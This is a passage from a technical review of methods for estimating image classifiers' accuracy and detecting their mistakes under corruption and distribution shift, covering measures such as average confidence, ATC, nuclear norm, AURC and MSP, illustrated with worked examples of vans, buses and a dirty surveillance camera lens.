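| Two certain vans, two certain buses | 1 | 0.84 | 1 | 0% |
| Four certain vans | 1 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 50% |
| All four undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

Average confidence and MaNo can't distinguish the first two rows. MaNo measures how sharply each image's prediction is concentrated, so swapping the classes in any row leaves it unchanged. The nuclear norm and the transport estimate both change when every prediction is "van", but they shouldn't if all four vehicles really are vans.

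In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared 12 such measures. For each of several classifiers, they computed every measure on many corrupted sets and tested how well a straight line fit the relationship between the measure and accuracy. The table gives the $R^2$ of this fit, averaged over the classifiers. CUB-200-C contains corrupted photographs of 200 kinds of bird. ImageNet-3D has six corruptions that depend on depth in the scene, such as fog that thickens with distance.

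| Measure | CIFAR-10-C | CUB-200-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.891 | 0.772 | 0.876 | 0.956 |
| ATC | 0.902 | 0.761 | 0.859 | 0.985 |
| Average energy | 0.884 | 0.796 | 0.711 | 0.690 |
| MaNo | 0.892 | 0.889 | 0.814 | 0.934 |
| Optimal transport | 0.986 | 0.956 | 0.979 | 0.964 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.992 | 0.989 | 0.981 | 0.975 |

The nuclear norm ranked first on three of the four benchmarks, and ATC ranked first on ImageNet-3D. Average energy, which had beaten average MSP in Peng and colleagues' experiments, did badly on both versions of ImageNet. The classifier seems to matter a lot, since the $R^2$ of average energy on ImageNet-C was 0.976 for a DenseNet and 0.269 for a ConvNeXt.

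Every measure based on confidence tracked ConvNeXt's error poorly on ImageNet-C. $R^2$ was 0.543 for average confidence and 0.409 for ATC, compared with 0.967 for the nuclear norm. The network's confidence must have fallen short of its accuracy by different amounts on different corruptions, because a constant shortfall would not have lowered $R^2$. The shortfall varied much less on ImageNet-3D, where average confidence had an $R^2$ of 0.969.

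For natural shifts, Deng and colleagues plotted real datasets against the lines fitted to corrupted ones. The real datasets lay close to the line with the nuclear norm, but ATC and DoC were less consistent with it on sketches and on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects in unusual positions. The numerical results for natural shifts instead measure how well each method ranks many classifiers by accuracy on one new dataset. They use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order is perfect and about 0 when it is random. On six variants of ImageNet, five of them natural, ATC averaged 0.942 and the nuclear norm 0.935. On Camelyon17, ATC's correlation was only 0.111, compared with 0.772 for the nuclear norm.

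Measures based on the spread of predictions can fail when classes are unevenly mixed. When Deng and colleagues made some classes in ImageNet-C much rarer than others, the nuclear norm and optimal transport became unreliable once the rarest class had fewer than 0.4 times as many images as the most common one, while average confidence and DoC kept working. A street camera that records fifty cars for every bus has a ratio of 0.02, far below that threshold.

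### Ordering test sets and predicting their error rates

A measure that correlates highly with error puts test sets in roughly the right order of difficulty, but it can still give the wrong error rates. Suppose a classifier's accuracy on three sets is 70%, 50% and 30%, and an estimator predicts 90%, 80% and 70%. The predictions are a linear function of the true accuracies, so $R^2$ is 1, yet they are too high by 20, 30 and 40 percentage points.

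DoC and average confidence show the same thing with real estimators. For any one classifier they differ by the constant $A-C$, so they always put test sets in the same order. Their predictions can still be several points apart. (Deng and colleagues report slightly different values of $R^2$ for the two, probably because they rescale the axes before fitting the line.)

The nuclear norm does not directly estimate accuracy, so an operator needs a line fitted to labelled sets to turn a value of 0.71 into an error rate. Average confidence, DoC and ATC do not need such a line. If accuracy varies between sets with a standard deviation of 20 points, estimates from the line are typically off by about 3 points when the fit has an $R^2$ of 0.98, and by about 7 points when it has an $R^2$ of 0.876. These figures apply only to sets like those used for the fit.

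### Two worlds with the same images

Garg and colleagues prove that no estimator can work for every shift. The accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on new images depends on $p'(y\mid x)$, the correct classes for those images. Perfect knowledge of the training distribution $p(x,y)$ and unlimited unlabelled images from the new distribution $p'(x)$ are not enough to determine accuracy unless a further assumption fixes $p'(y\mid x)$. Estimating accuracy is in this sense as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

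They illustrate this with two bell-shaped classes, but an example with vans and buses also works. Each picture shows a vehicle with or without a row of windows. Vans never show windows, and buses show them half the time. The training data contain 50 vans and 50 buses, so 75 pictures have no windows and 25 do. The classifier answers "bus" if it sees windows and "van" otherwise. It mislabels the 25 buses without windows, an error rate of 25%.

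A new batch of 100 unlabelled pictures has 60 without windows and 40 with them. If pictures without windows still show vans two times out of three, those 60 contain 40 vans and 20 buses, and the error rate is 20%. The same batch could also arise if vans and buses look the same as before but buses have become more common. It would then contain 20 vans and 80 buses, with no windows showing on half of the buses, and the error rate would be 40%.

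| | Vans without windows | Buses without windows | Buses with windows | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25% |
| First world | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20% |
| Second world | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40% |

The images are the same in both worlds, so every confidence, threshold count, agreement and nuclear norm is the same. Any estimator must give the same answer for both and will be wrong by at least 10 points in one of them. The first world is a covariate shift, because $p(y\mid x)$ is unchanged. The second is a label shift, because the classes have changed in frequency but not in appearance. Someone who knew which shift had occurred could calculate the error rate exactly.

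Corruption benchmarks rule out the second world because each corrupted image keeps the label of its original, as Lu and colleagues state in describing ImageNet-C. Every corrupted set also contains the same photographs as the clean one, so the mix of classes stays the same. On ImageNet that mix is even, which the nuclear norm and the transport estimate need to do well. Images from a real street camera may have an uneven mix of classes, and that mix can change because traffic changes with the weather.

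Even when the labels and the mix of classes stay fixed, the error rate can't be determined from the corrupted images alone. If covariate shift only made some familiar kinds of image more common, one could reweight the mistakes on labelled images to match. But heavy noise produces images unlike any in training, so there are no suitable labelled images to reweight. ATC's accuracy on ImageNet-C therefore depends on an empirical regularity. For most networks and for the corruptions in the benchmark, the share of doubtful answers grows at about the same rate as the share of wrong ones.

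### Alarms for harmful shifts

Techapanurak and Okatani wanted a warning only when a shift harms classification, and an estimate of accuracy can provide one. A test for any difference between old and new images is unsuitable because, with enough images, it will also detect harmless changes.

Zang and colleagues propose this for radar detectors, which face changing background echoes. Retraining a detector takes computing power, and if the detector labels the new data itself, errors can accumulate with unnecessary retraining. They would therefore adapt the detector only after the estimate shows a substantial loss of performance. On measured radar data, their transport estimates were more accurate than the earlier label-free methods they tested. But the method uses the class proportions from training as its reference, so a real change in the mix of targets could be mistaken for a loss of performance.

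Suppose the operator in the worked example wants a warning when accuracy drops below 50%. True accuracy is 40%, but only ATC, which estimates 44%, would trigger the warning. Average confidence estimates 60% and DoC estimates 56%. An operator whose estimator is usually within 5 points could set the threshold at 55% instead, and accept some false alarms when true accuracy is 52% or 54%.

No margin protects against the second world of vans and buses, because its unlabelled pictures are identical to those in the first. If the operator tolerates an error rate of 30%, only the first world is acceptable. A small random sample of labels can distinguish the two. With 100 labelled pictures, an alarm set to sound at 38 or more mistakes would do so about 5% of the time if the true error rate were 30%, and about 70% of the time if it were 40%. With 400 labelled pictures and an alarm set at 136 or more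 mistakes, the false alarm rate would be about the same, but the alarm would detect an error rate of 40% more than 99% of the time.

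## Finding the misclassified images among corrupted ones

Suppose the surveillance camera takes three sets of 100 images, with light, moderate and heavy dirt on the lens. The classifier mislabels 20% of the first set, 40% of the second and 60% of the third. A severity score assigns each image a 1, 2 or 3 according to the amount of dirt. Across the three sets, the error rate is an exact linear function of the average score. But all the images within a set have the same score, so the score's AUROC for detecting misclassified images within that set is 0.5.

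Pooling the sets makes the same score look better. The pool contains 120 mistakes and 180 right answers, which form 21,600 pairs. In 11,600 of these, the mistake comes from a dirtier set than the right answer and scores higher. In another 6,400, both images come from the same set and tie. With ties counting half, the pooled AUROC is (11,600 + 3,200)/21,600, or about 0.69. That figure comes entirely from differences between the sets, so it doesn't help the operator decide which images from the dirtiest set to trust.

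A rank score that places every misclassified image above every correctly classified one within a set, and always spreads the set's scores evenly between 0 and 1, would have the same average for every set. That average would therefore not show which sets have higher error rates, even though the score ranks the images within each set perfectly.

| Score | Average predicts the error rate | AUROC within each set | AUROC over the pool |
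|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Exactly | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Rank within the set | Not at all | 1 | 0.94 |

The rank score's pooled AUROC is below 1 because some right answers from the cleanest set score higher than some mistakes from the dirtiest.

The mix of images can also change which score does better in a pooled comparison. Suppose a third score separates mistakes from right answers with an AUROC of 0.65, whichever sets the two come from. The severity score does better in the pool, with an AUROC of 0.69. If nearly all the images came from one set, the severity score's AUROC would drop to about 0.5, and the third score would do better.

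*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) tests whether the ranking of real scores reverses in this way when the mix of corruptions changes. It compares maximum softmax probability (MSP), entropy, energy and the gap between the top two logits as detectors of a ResNet-50's mistakes on ImageNet-C. The classifier's error ranged from 24.7% under the mildest brightness corruption to 93.0% under the strongest impulse noise, so the mix could matter a great deal. But when the scores were compared on a different mix, the 95% interval for each winner's lead stayed above −0.01, so no winner fell far behind. All four scores use the same logits, which may make reversals less likely than between a logit-based score and a distance-based one.

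### Risk-coverage curves

An operator who rejects doubtful images wants to know how many wrong answers remain among the accepted ones. Coverage is the share of images accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Lowering the confidence threshold raises coverage, and the risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes.

Suppose a classifier labels five images and, in order from most to least confident, is right, right, wrong, right and wrong.

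| Images accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes accepted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Selective risk | 0% | 0% | 33% | 25% | 40% |

The area under this curve (AURC) is the average of the last row, about 0.20. For $N$ images,

$$\text{AURC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\text{mistakes among the }k\text{ most confident answers}}{k}.$$

A lower AURC is better. On a large set with error rate $r$, a random score has an AURC of about $r$, and a perfect one has an AURC of $r+(1-r)\ln(1-r)$. With an error rate of 40%, these are 0.40 and 0.09. Some papers report excess AURC, or e-AURC, which is the AURC minus the best possible value.

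Jaeger and colleagues prefer AURC to AUROC because it also reflects how many mistakes the classifier makes. They illustrate the difference with ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout on clean CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and its AURC was lower, and therefore better, on both. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, dropout's AURC was 0.269 and ConfidNet's was 0.290.

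### The weight of a confident mistake

The first few steps of a risk-coverage curve depend on very few images. If the most confident answer of all is wrong, the selective risk starts at 100%, and it takes many right answers to bring it down. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC therefore gives too much weight to confident mistakes. A mistake at rank $t$ among $N$ answers adds

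$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=t}^{N}\frac{1}{k}$$

to the AURC. With 1,000 answers, the most confident mistake can count nearly 11 times as much as one in the middle of the ranking.

AURC can improve even when both accuracy and AUROC get worse, as Traub and colleagues show with an invented example of 20 predictions. They also found a real case on CIFAR-10, where the system with lower accuracy and lower AUROC had the better AURC. The other system made 446 mistakes, but four very confident ones accounted for much of the harm to its AURC. Those four were on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images, so AURC may partly measure faults in the test labels.

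Their alternative uses the generalized risk, which divides the accepted mistakes by all the images, including the rejected ones. In the five-image example, the generalized risks are 0%, 0%, 20%, 20% and 40%. The area under this curve is the AUGRC. A mistake at the top of the ranking now counts only twice as much as one in the middle. For a classifier with accuracy $a$ and a score with AUROC $A$ for its mistakes,

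$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-A)\,a(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2.$$

The AUGRC is half the probability that, of two randomly drawn images, either both are misclassified or one is misclassified and has higher confidence than the other, which is classified correctly. In the pool of dirty-lens images, where accuracy is 60%, the AUGRC is 0.156 for the severity score and 0.093 for the rank score. A perfect score would have an AUGRC of 0.08, and a random one 0.2.

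The formula also shows that AUGRC and AUROC can rank two scores differently only if the accuracy $a$ differs. When both scores are computed for the same classifier on the same images, $a$ is the same, so the two metrics must rank them in the same order. Selective risk is still useful at a single threshold, where it gives the probability that an accepted answer is wrong.

Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of the six ordinary test sets that Traub and colleagues examined. But all 13 methods kept their ranks on corrupted CIFAR-10, and the top seven kept theirs on corrupted CIFAR-100. The criticism of AURC therefore does little to weaken earlier conclusions about these two benchmarks.

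### Scores from four fields in one test

Jaeger and colleagues built FD-Shifts to compare scores from misclassification detection, OOD detection, selective classification and uncertainty estimation, which researchers had mostly tested separately. The study covers six training datasets and several kinds of shift, including all 15 standard corruptions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at five severities. It uses small convolutional networks and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

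The table gives AURC times 1,000 for the transformer trained on CIFAR-100. In the last column, the unknown classes come from CIFAR-10, and the test leaves out known-class images that the classifier gets wrong.

| Score | Clean images | Corrupted images | Unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 14.2 | 69.0 | 238 |
| Entropy | 14.2 | 68.6 | 236 |
| Maximum logit | 23.5 | 79.0 | 226 |
| Mahalanobis | 21.4 | 83.4 | 219 |

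On corrupted images, an average of 6.9% of accepted answers were wrong with MSP and 8.3% with Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance was the best of the four scores at detecting unknown classes, followed by maximum logit, entropy and MSP. A researcher who chose a score on that basis would have picked the worst one for finding mistakes among corrupted images.

The choice of network affected AURC more than the choice of score did. On corrupted CIFAR-100, MSP had an AURC of 289 with the convolutional network, more than four times its value with the transformer. Much of that difference must come from the number of mistakes each network made, since AURC rises with the error rate.

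Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across the full range of shifts. They count MSP averaged over Monte Carlo dropout passes as one of these baselines, but it did not reliably improve on plain MSP. On corrupted CIFAR-10, dropout lowered the convolutional network's value from 93.0 to 81.4 and raised the transformer's from 9.77 to 18.2.

Rounding had also put MSP at a disadvantage in many earlier comparisons. Computers usually store probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent values extremely close to 1. If the other classes have a combined probability below roughly one in twenty million, the top probability is rounded to exactly 1. Predictions that leave $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-12}$ for the other classes then get the same score, although the first is more likely to be wrong. Maximum logit and energy avoid this problem because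 they use the logits, which still differ.

This affected 82% of the transformer's predictions on clean CIFAR-10 images. Recomputing the probabilities with 64-bit numbers raised MSP's AUROC for detecting mistakes from 85.9% to 94.9%. The gain was 5.5 points on a task with ImageNet photographs. It was much smaller with convolutional networks, and on CIFAR-100 it was only 0.2 points even with the transformer. The gain should also shrink as corruption lowers confidence. Jaeger and colleagues recommend either 64-bit numbers or temperature scaling before the softmax. A paper that reports a large gain over MSP on a recent, highly accurate network should state which precision it used.

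### Corrupted and unknown images together

A similar result holds at ImageNet's scale. One test in *ImageNet-OOD* measures how well a score separates correctly classified ImageNet-C images from both misclassified ones and photographs of unknown classes. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 13 convolutional networks. The second column uses ordinary ImageNet images instead of corrupted ones.

| Score | Corrupted images and unknown classes | Ordinary images and unknown classes |
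|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.8% | 86.9% |
| Maximum logit | 76.9% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 75.5% | 83.1% |
| Cosine | 73.5% | 84.8% |
| ViM | 70.7% | 82.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 57.1% | 65.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 51.9% | 55.0% |

MSP's 80.8% compares with 55.5% in the unknown-class test, which treated every corrupted image as one to accept.

These figures show that the two distances are poor guides to whether an answer is right, but they don't isolate mistakes among corrupted images, because every unknown-class photograph also counts as a failure. Cosine similarity trailed MSP by 7 points here, although it was the best score in Techapanurak and Okatani's set-level test on ImageNet. The comparison is imperfect because they trained a network with a special last layer, while these 13 networks have ordinary ones. Still, the change in ranking is what one would expect if a score needs different properties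 to predict an error rate than to find individual mistakes.

The second column also helps explain why newer scores seemed better than MSP. Maximum logit beat MSP by 0.7 points when the task was only to separate ordinary images from unknown classes, but lost by 2.8 points when misclassified ordinary images counted as failures along with the unknown-class images.

The researchers resolved this puzzle by comparing how the two scores ranked different groups of images. Both ranked the unknown-class images almost identically, and MSP ranked correctly classified images as slightly more familiar than maximum logit did. The main difference was in the misclassified ordinary images, which maximum logit ranked as more familiar than MSP did. This helps on an unknown-class test, because those images belong to known classes, but it is a disadvantage when the goal is to catch mistakes.

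Capelli and colleagues found a similar division with their multi-layer score, MACS. On the vision transformer, MACS was better than MSP at flagging corrupted CIFAR-100 images. MSP was better at finding the same network's mistakes on clean images, with an AUROC of 0.90 against 0.87 for MACS. A single-layer Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 0.72 on that task, and with VGG16 it fell to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

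### Why MSP finds mistakes well

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, explain MSP's advantage by comparing the best possible rules for the two tasks. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejected image costs $c$, which is less than 1. Accepting an image has an expected cost of one minus the probability that the answer is right. For a classifier that always picks the most probable class, the best policy is therefore

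$$\text{accept if}\quad \max_y p(y\mid x)\ge 1-c.$$

This is Chow's rule, from the 1950s. MSP is the network's own estimate of the quantity on the left.

The best rule for detecting OOD images compares how common an image is in the two distributions. If a share $\pi$ of incoming images is in-distribution, and the two kinds of error cost the same, it is

$$\text{accept if}\quad \frac{p(x\mid\text{in})}{p(x\mid\text{out})}>\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

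The correct class doesn't appear in this rule at all, which is why following it can lead to bad decisions about mistakes.

An example with two classes on a line illustrates the conflict. Vans and buses are equally common, and their positions follow normal distributions centered at −2 and +2, respectively, each with a standard deviation of 1. The probability of "bus" at position $x$ is then $1/(1+e^{-4x})$.

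| Position | Distance to the nearest class centre | Probability of "bus" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 4 | Almost 1 |

A distance score rates the image at 6 as much more anomalous than the one at 0.1. But if vans and buses follow these distributions, the answer "bus" is almost certainly right at 6 and wrong 40% of the time at 0.1. An image of an unknown class could also land at 6, and MSP would not flag it.

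Corruption can move an image towards the boundary between classes or further from the training data. If blur removes the features that distinguish a bus from a van, the image moves towards the boundary and its maximum softmax probability (MSP) falls. A colour cast may only increase the distance from the training data. A score that follows Chow's rule reacts mainly to the first kind of change.

The argument doesn't guarantee success on corrupted images, because the network learned its probabilities from clean ones. MSP can be far too high and still be useful for finding mistakes if the images are in the right order. But the same MSP may correspond to different accuracies under different corruptions. If an MSP of 0.7 goes with 70% accuracy under fog and 40% under noise, mistakes under noise will be too low in a pooled ranking of likely mistakes.

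The measured differences on clean images agree with the theory. Zhu and colleagues tested how well each score finds mistakes, using a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, and found an AUROC of 84.9% for MSP, 77.7% for maximum logit and 76.8% for energy. With a larger network, a WideResNet, the AUROCs were closer, at 88.5%, 85.6% and 85.1%. Training a network to recognise outliers or to limit the size of its logits made MSP worse at finding mistakes.

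Better calibration did not reliably help either. Label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less than full probability for the correct class, lowered the ResNet-110's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 90.1% to 81.4%. Zhu and colleagues explain that such methods reduce overconfidence by lowering confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones, which can make the two harder to separate. Temperature scaling hardly changed the results. A network's average confidence can therefore become a better estimate of its error rate on a whole set even as its confidence on each image becomes less useful for finding individual mistakes.

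### Whether better classifiers have easier mistakes

Averly and Chao compared five scores on many ImageNet classifiers: MSP, maximum logit, energy, ViM and GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients. With the threshold set to accept 95% of correctly classified ordinary images, MSP accepted the smallest share of misclassified ones for every classifier. It was generally the best score on shifted images too. These were newly collected photographs, photographs chosen because a classifier had failed on them, renditions and sketches. The result therefore supports the ImageNet-C findings, but it does not replicate them on corrupted images.

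MSP had a particular advantage in separating correctly classified shifted images from misclassified ordinary ones. The other scores tended to overlap for these two groups, since both can look moderately unfamiliar. A camera operator would face the same difficulty on a day when only some images are dirty.

Averly and Chao conclude that the remaining mistakes of more robust classifiers are easier to find. This conclusion rests partly on F1 scores, which higher accuracy alone can raise. Their evidence on ordinary images is stronger because it uses the share of mistakes that pass the threshold, which doesn't automatically rise or fall with accuracy. On these images, more accurate classifiers generally let a smaller share through. One exception was a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe that included label smoothing. It was more accurate than many of the others, but its mistakes were harder to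 find.

Results from FD-Shifts partly agree. With MSP computed in 64-bit precision, the more accurate of the two networks also had the higher AUROC for detecting its own mistakes on five of the six clean test sets. Jaeger and colleagues nevertheless describe the two networks' rankings as on par and attribute the transformer's lower AURC to its accuracy.

Accuracy on clean images is a weaker guide to how easily a classifier's mistakes can be found on corrupted ones. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a DenseNet was more accurate than a ResNet-110 on clean CIFAR-100, and its mistakes were easier to find, with an AUROC of 86.2% compared with 84.9%. On corrupted images, the ResNet-110's mistakes were easier to find, with an AUROC of 77.4% compared with 75.9% for the DenseNet. An operator choosing between classifiers would need to test both on corrupted images with known labels.

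### Methods that improve on MSP

MSP is the best of the common scores, but it isn't necessarily good. Zhu and colleagues measured its AUROC for detecting misclassified images on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, averaged over 15 corruptions and five severities. They also tested a training method designed to find flat minima, which are settings of the network's weights where small changes raise the loss only slightly.

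Their method combines two existing techniques. Sharpness-aware minimization changes the weights slightly in the direction that most increases the training loss, then updates the original weights to reduce the loss at that worse point. Stochastic weight averaging averages the weights from different stages of training. Zhu and colleagues reason that if small changes to the weights don't alter a right answer, the network probably gives that answer by a wide margin. This should leave a larger gap in confidence between right answers and mistakes.

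| Network | CIFAR-10-C, standard training | CIFAR-10-C, flat minima | CIFAR-100-C, standard training | CIFAR-100-C, flat minima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 79.9% | 85.2% | 77.4% | 80.6% |
| WideResNet | 83.3% | 88.1% | 79.7% | 82.7% |
| DenseNet | 81.8% | 85.7% | 75.9% | 79.3% |

With standard training, the AUROCs on clean CIFAR-10 were between 90% and 93%, so corruption lowered them by about 10 points for all three networks. Flat minima recovered between a third and a half of that drop. Both cases use MSP as the score, so the improvement came from a better network.

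The same study found that a network can become more accurate late in training while its confidence becomes less useful for detecting its mistakes. Flat minima largely removed this problem too. Without them, the mistakes of the most accurate version of a network may be harder to detect than those of an earlier version.

Even with the improvement, many mistakes go undetected. For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10-C, a threshold that accepted 95% of the right answers also accepted 70% of the mistakes with standard training and 64% with flat minima. If a corrupted set produced 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones, the standard network's detector would accept 665 of the right answers and about 210 of the wrong ones, so the error rate among accepted answers would fall only from 30% to 24%. To reject more of the mistakes, the operator would have to reject many more right answers.

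*RAT* (2025) replaces MSP with the robust radius, the size of the smallest change to an image that alters the classifier's prediction. A small radius means the image lies close to the boundary between two classes. The paper also introduces a training method that accounts for this radius and needs no additional data. On CIFAR-10-C, the approach detected misclassified images better than the baselines under all 15 types of corruption.

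The radius still measures how close the classifier is to giving a different answer. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, instead look for information that MSP misses. If $c(h)$ is the MSP for an image with features $h$, a small change $\delta$ in the features gives

$$c(h+\delta)\approx c(h)+\nabla c(h)^\top\delta.$$

The last term is zero when $\delta$ is perpendicular to the gradient $\nabla c(h)$, so MSP barely responds to changes in those directions. Some of these changes might still indicate that the classifier is wrong.

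Shin and Kim found that existing feature-based scores do little to fill this gap when combined with MSP. They attribute this to redundancy, because those scores measure how clearly the features separate the classes, which MSP already reflects. This would explain why a feature distance can respond strongly to corruption yet contribute almost nothing to finding misclassified images.

Their own method, CANARY, chooses all its settings on in-distribution data. Across five networks and many shifts, it matched or improved on the baseline in 382 of 385 comparisons by e-AURC and in 379 by AUROC, and its worst loss in AUROC was 0.0002. Because those counts include ties, they are better evidence that the method is safe to add than of how much it helps. The gains were larger for networks whose MSP predicted mistakes less well, and they could be forecast from a measurement on clean validation images.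 They were largest on natural shifts such as ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

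## How far results on synthetic corruptions carry over to real changes in images

Most tests of whether out-of-distribution scores track a classifier's errors use photographs corrupted by software. The results may not carry over to real changes, such as mud, dusk or poor exposure settings on a surveillance camera, if the synthetic corruptions are largely redundant, if the networks were trained on similar ones, or if real changes affect images in other ways. If a score no longer rose with the error rate under real changes, the claim that scores track error would fail. If it still rose but the line relating score to error was different, the claim would hold, but error estimates based on the original line would be less accurate.

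### Corruptions that repeat one another

Laugros and two co-authors devised a test of whether two corruptions expose the same weakness. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, train three copies of a network. The standard copy sees only clean images, while copies $m_1$ and $m_2$ also train on images with corruption $c_1$ or $c_2$. The robustness of copy $m$ to corruption $c$ is the share of its clean accuracy that it keeps, $R_c^m=A_c/A_{\text{clean}}$. The overlapping score is then

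$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}.$$

Each fraction compares the benefit of training on the other corruption with the benefit of training on the corruption itself. Suppose the standard copy keeps 50% of its accuracy under blur, a copy trained on blur keeps 90%, and a copy trained on noise keeps 60%. Noise training gives 25% of the possible benefit under blur. If blur training gives 35% of the possible benefit under noise, the overlapping score is 0.30. Identical corruptions score 1, and corruptions for which training on one doesn't help with the other score 0.

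On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the noises in ImageNet-C overlapped heavily with one another. Blurs, noises, pixelation and JPEG compression, all of which damage fine texture, also overlapped significantly. Two network designs gave very similar scores.

Eight of the 15 main corruption types (three noises, four blurs and pixelation) contribute most to the overlap, so ImageNet-C scores depend more on robustness to texture damage than on robustness to, say, changes in brightness. The table shows corruption errors, where lower is better, for a ResNet-50 and for versions trained with methods meant to make them robust. ANT trains a network on noise that a second network learns to make as harmful as possible.

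| Training | Eight overlapping types | Other seven types | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylised images | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

The last two columns are new corruptions that do not overlap with any in ImageNet-C. Border fills the edge of the image with one shade, and obstruction does the same to a randomly placed square. Three of the four robust networks did worse than the standard network on both. This is a serious gap for the camera's operator, because a lump of mud on the lens resembles obstruction more than any of the 15 main types.

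Redundancy makes a correlation between average score and error rate look more certain than it is. With 75 independent sets, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.87. If the sets contained only as much information as six independent ones, the interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.98. ImageNet-C must fall between these cases. The overlapping scores can't show where, because they measure how robustness to one corruption transfers to another, not whether an out-of-distribution score errs in the same direction on both.

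Redundancy among corruption types also changes the correlation. Suppose a score equals the error rate on the 40 sets from the eight overlapping types and is uncorrelated with it on the other 35, and that the score and the error rate each have the same average and spread in both groups. The correlation over all 75 sets is then 40/75, or 0.53. With only two of the eight overlapping types in the benchmark, it would be 10/45, or 0.22.

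Guillory and colleagues offer the best reply to the concern about overlap between corruptions. They kept similar corruptions together when they held some out, and their best predictions were still off by only 3.9 points. Overlap therefore mostly casts doubt on the size and certainty of the reported correlations. These correlations are no evidence either way about kinds of damage outside the benchmark, such as obstruction.

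A better choice of corruptions can make results carry over better to real changes in images. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), a follow-up by the same three researchers, sorted 40 corruptions into six categories by how much they overlap. Across 21 networks, the losses of accuracy under two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when both were in the same category and 0.10 when they were in different ones. The researchers then drew three corruptions from each category and compared the resulting benchmarks with five sets of unmodified or hand-made pictures, including ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. The average correlation was 0.75, compared with at most 0.70 for ImageNet-C and its companion ImageNet-P. The gain is modest, and the older benchmarks did better on ImageNet-V2.

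### Damage that networks have already seen

The rule against training on ImageNet-C's corruptions still allows training on images that look similar to them. For example, overlaying several shifted copies of a picture produces something like motion blur. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found that networks trained on such overlays did much better on motion blur, although they had never trained on it.

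To measure resemblance, they describe an image transformation $t$ by the average change it makes to a network's features, $f(t)$. The minimal sample distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption $c$ is

$$d=\min_{a}\,\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}[f(c)]\big\rVert,$$

where $a$ runs over many random samples from the scheme. They take the minimum because a few similar examples are enough. When they mixed impulse noise and motion blur in training, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy images was almost zero. Across 512 augmentation schemes, a smaller distance went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

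They then wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, while matching ImageNet-C's overall difficulty for a standard ResNet-50. The table gives error rates.

| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

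Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, lowered the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the dissimilar corruptions. DeepAugment with AugMix, the combination behind ResNet-50's best leaderboard entry, kept a little over half of its ImageNet-C gain on the dissimilar corruptions. Five networks that owe their robustness mainly to things other than data augmentation showed no consistent drop, so the new corruptions are not simply harder.

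Ordinary training photographs can have the same effect without any augmentation. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024), a ResNet-50 trained on real photographs kept 70% of its clean accuracy under shot noise, while its counterpart trained on generated images kept 12%. The paper attributes this to common corruptions that are already present in real datasets but missing from generated images. The second network was also much less accurate on clean images (43% against 80%), so the missing corruptions may not be the whole cause.

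The problem should be worse for networks trained on pictures from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a very large collection of web images with captions, and easily found pictures that resemble each family of ImageNet-C corruptions. They built a replacement benchmark from six distortions that should be rare even online:

- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small pictures of similar colour.
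- Glitch shifts strips of the picture and its colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraw the picture as bent line segments.
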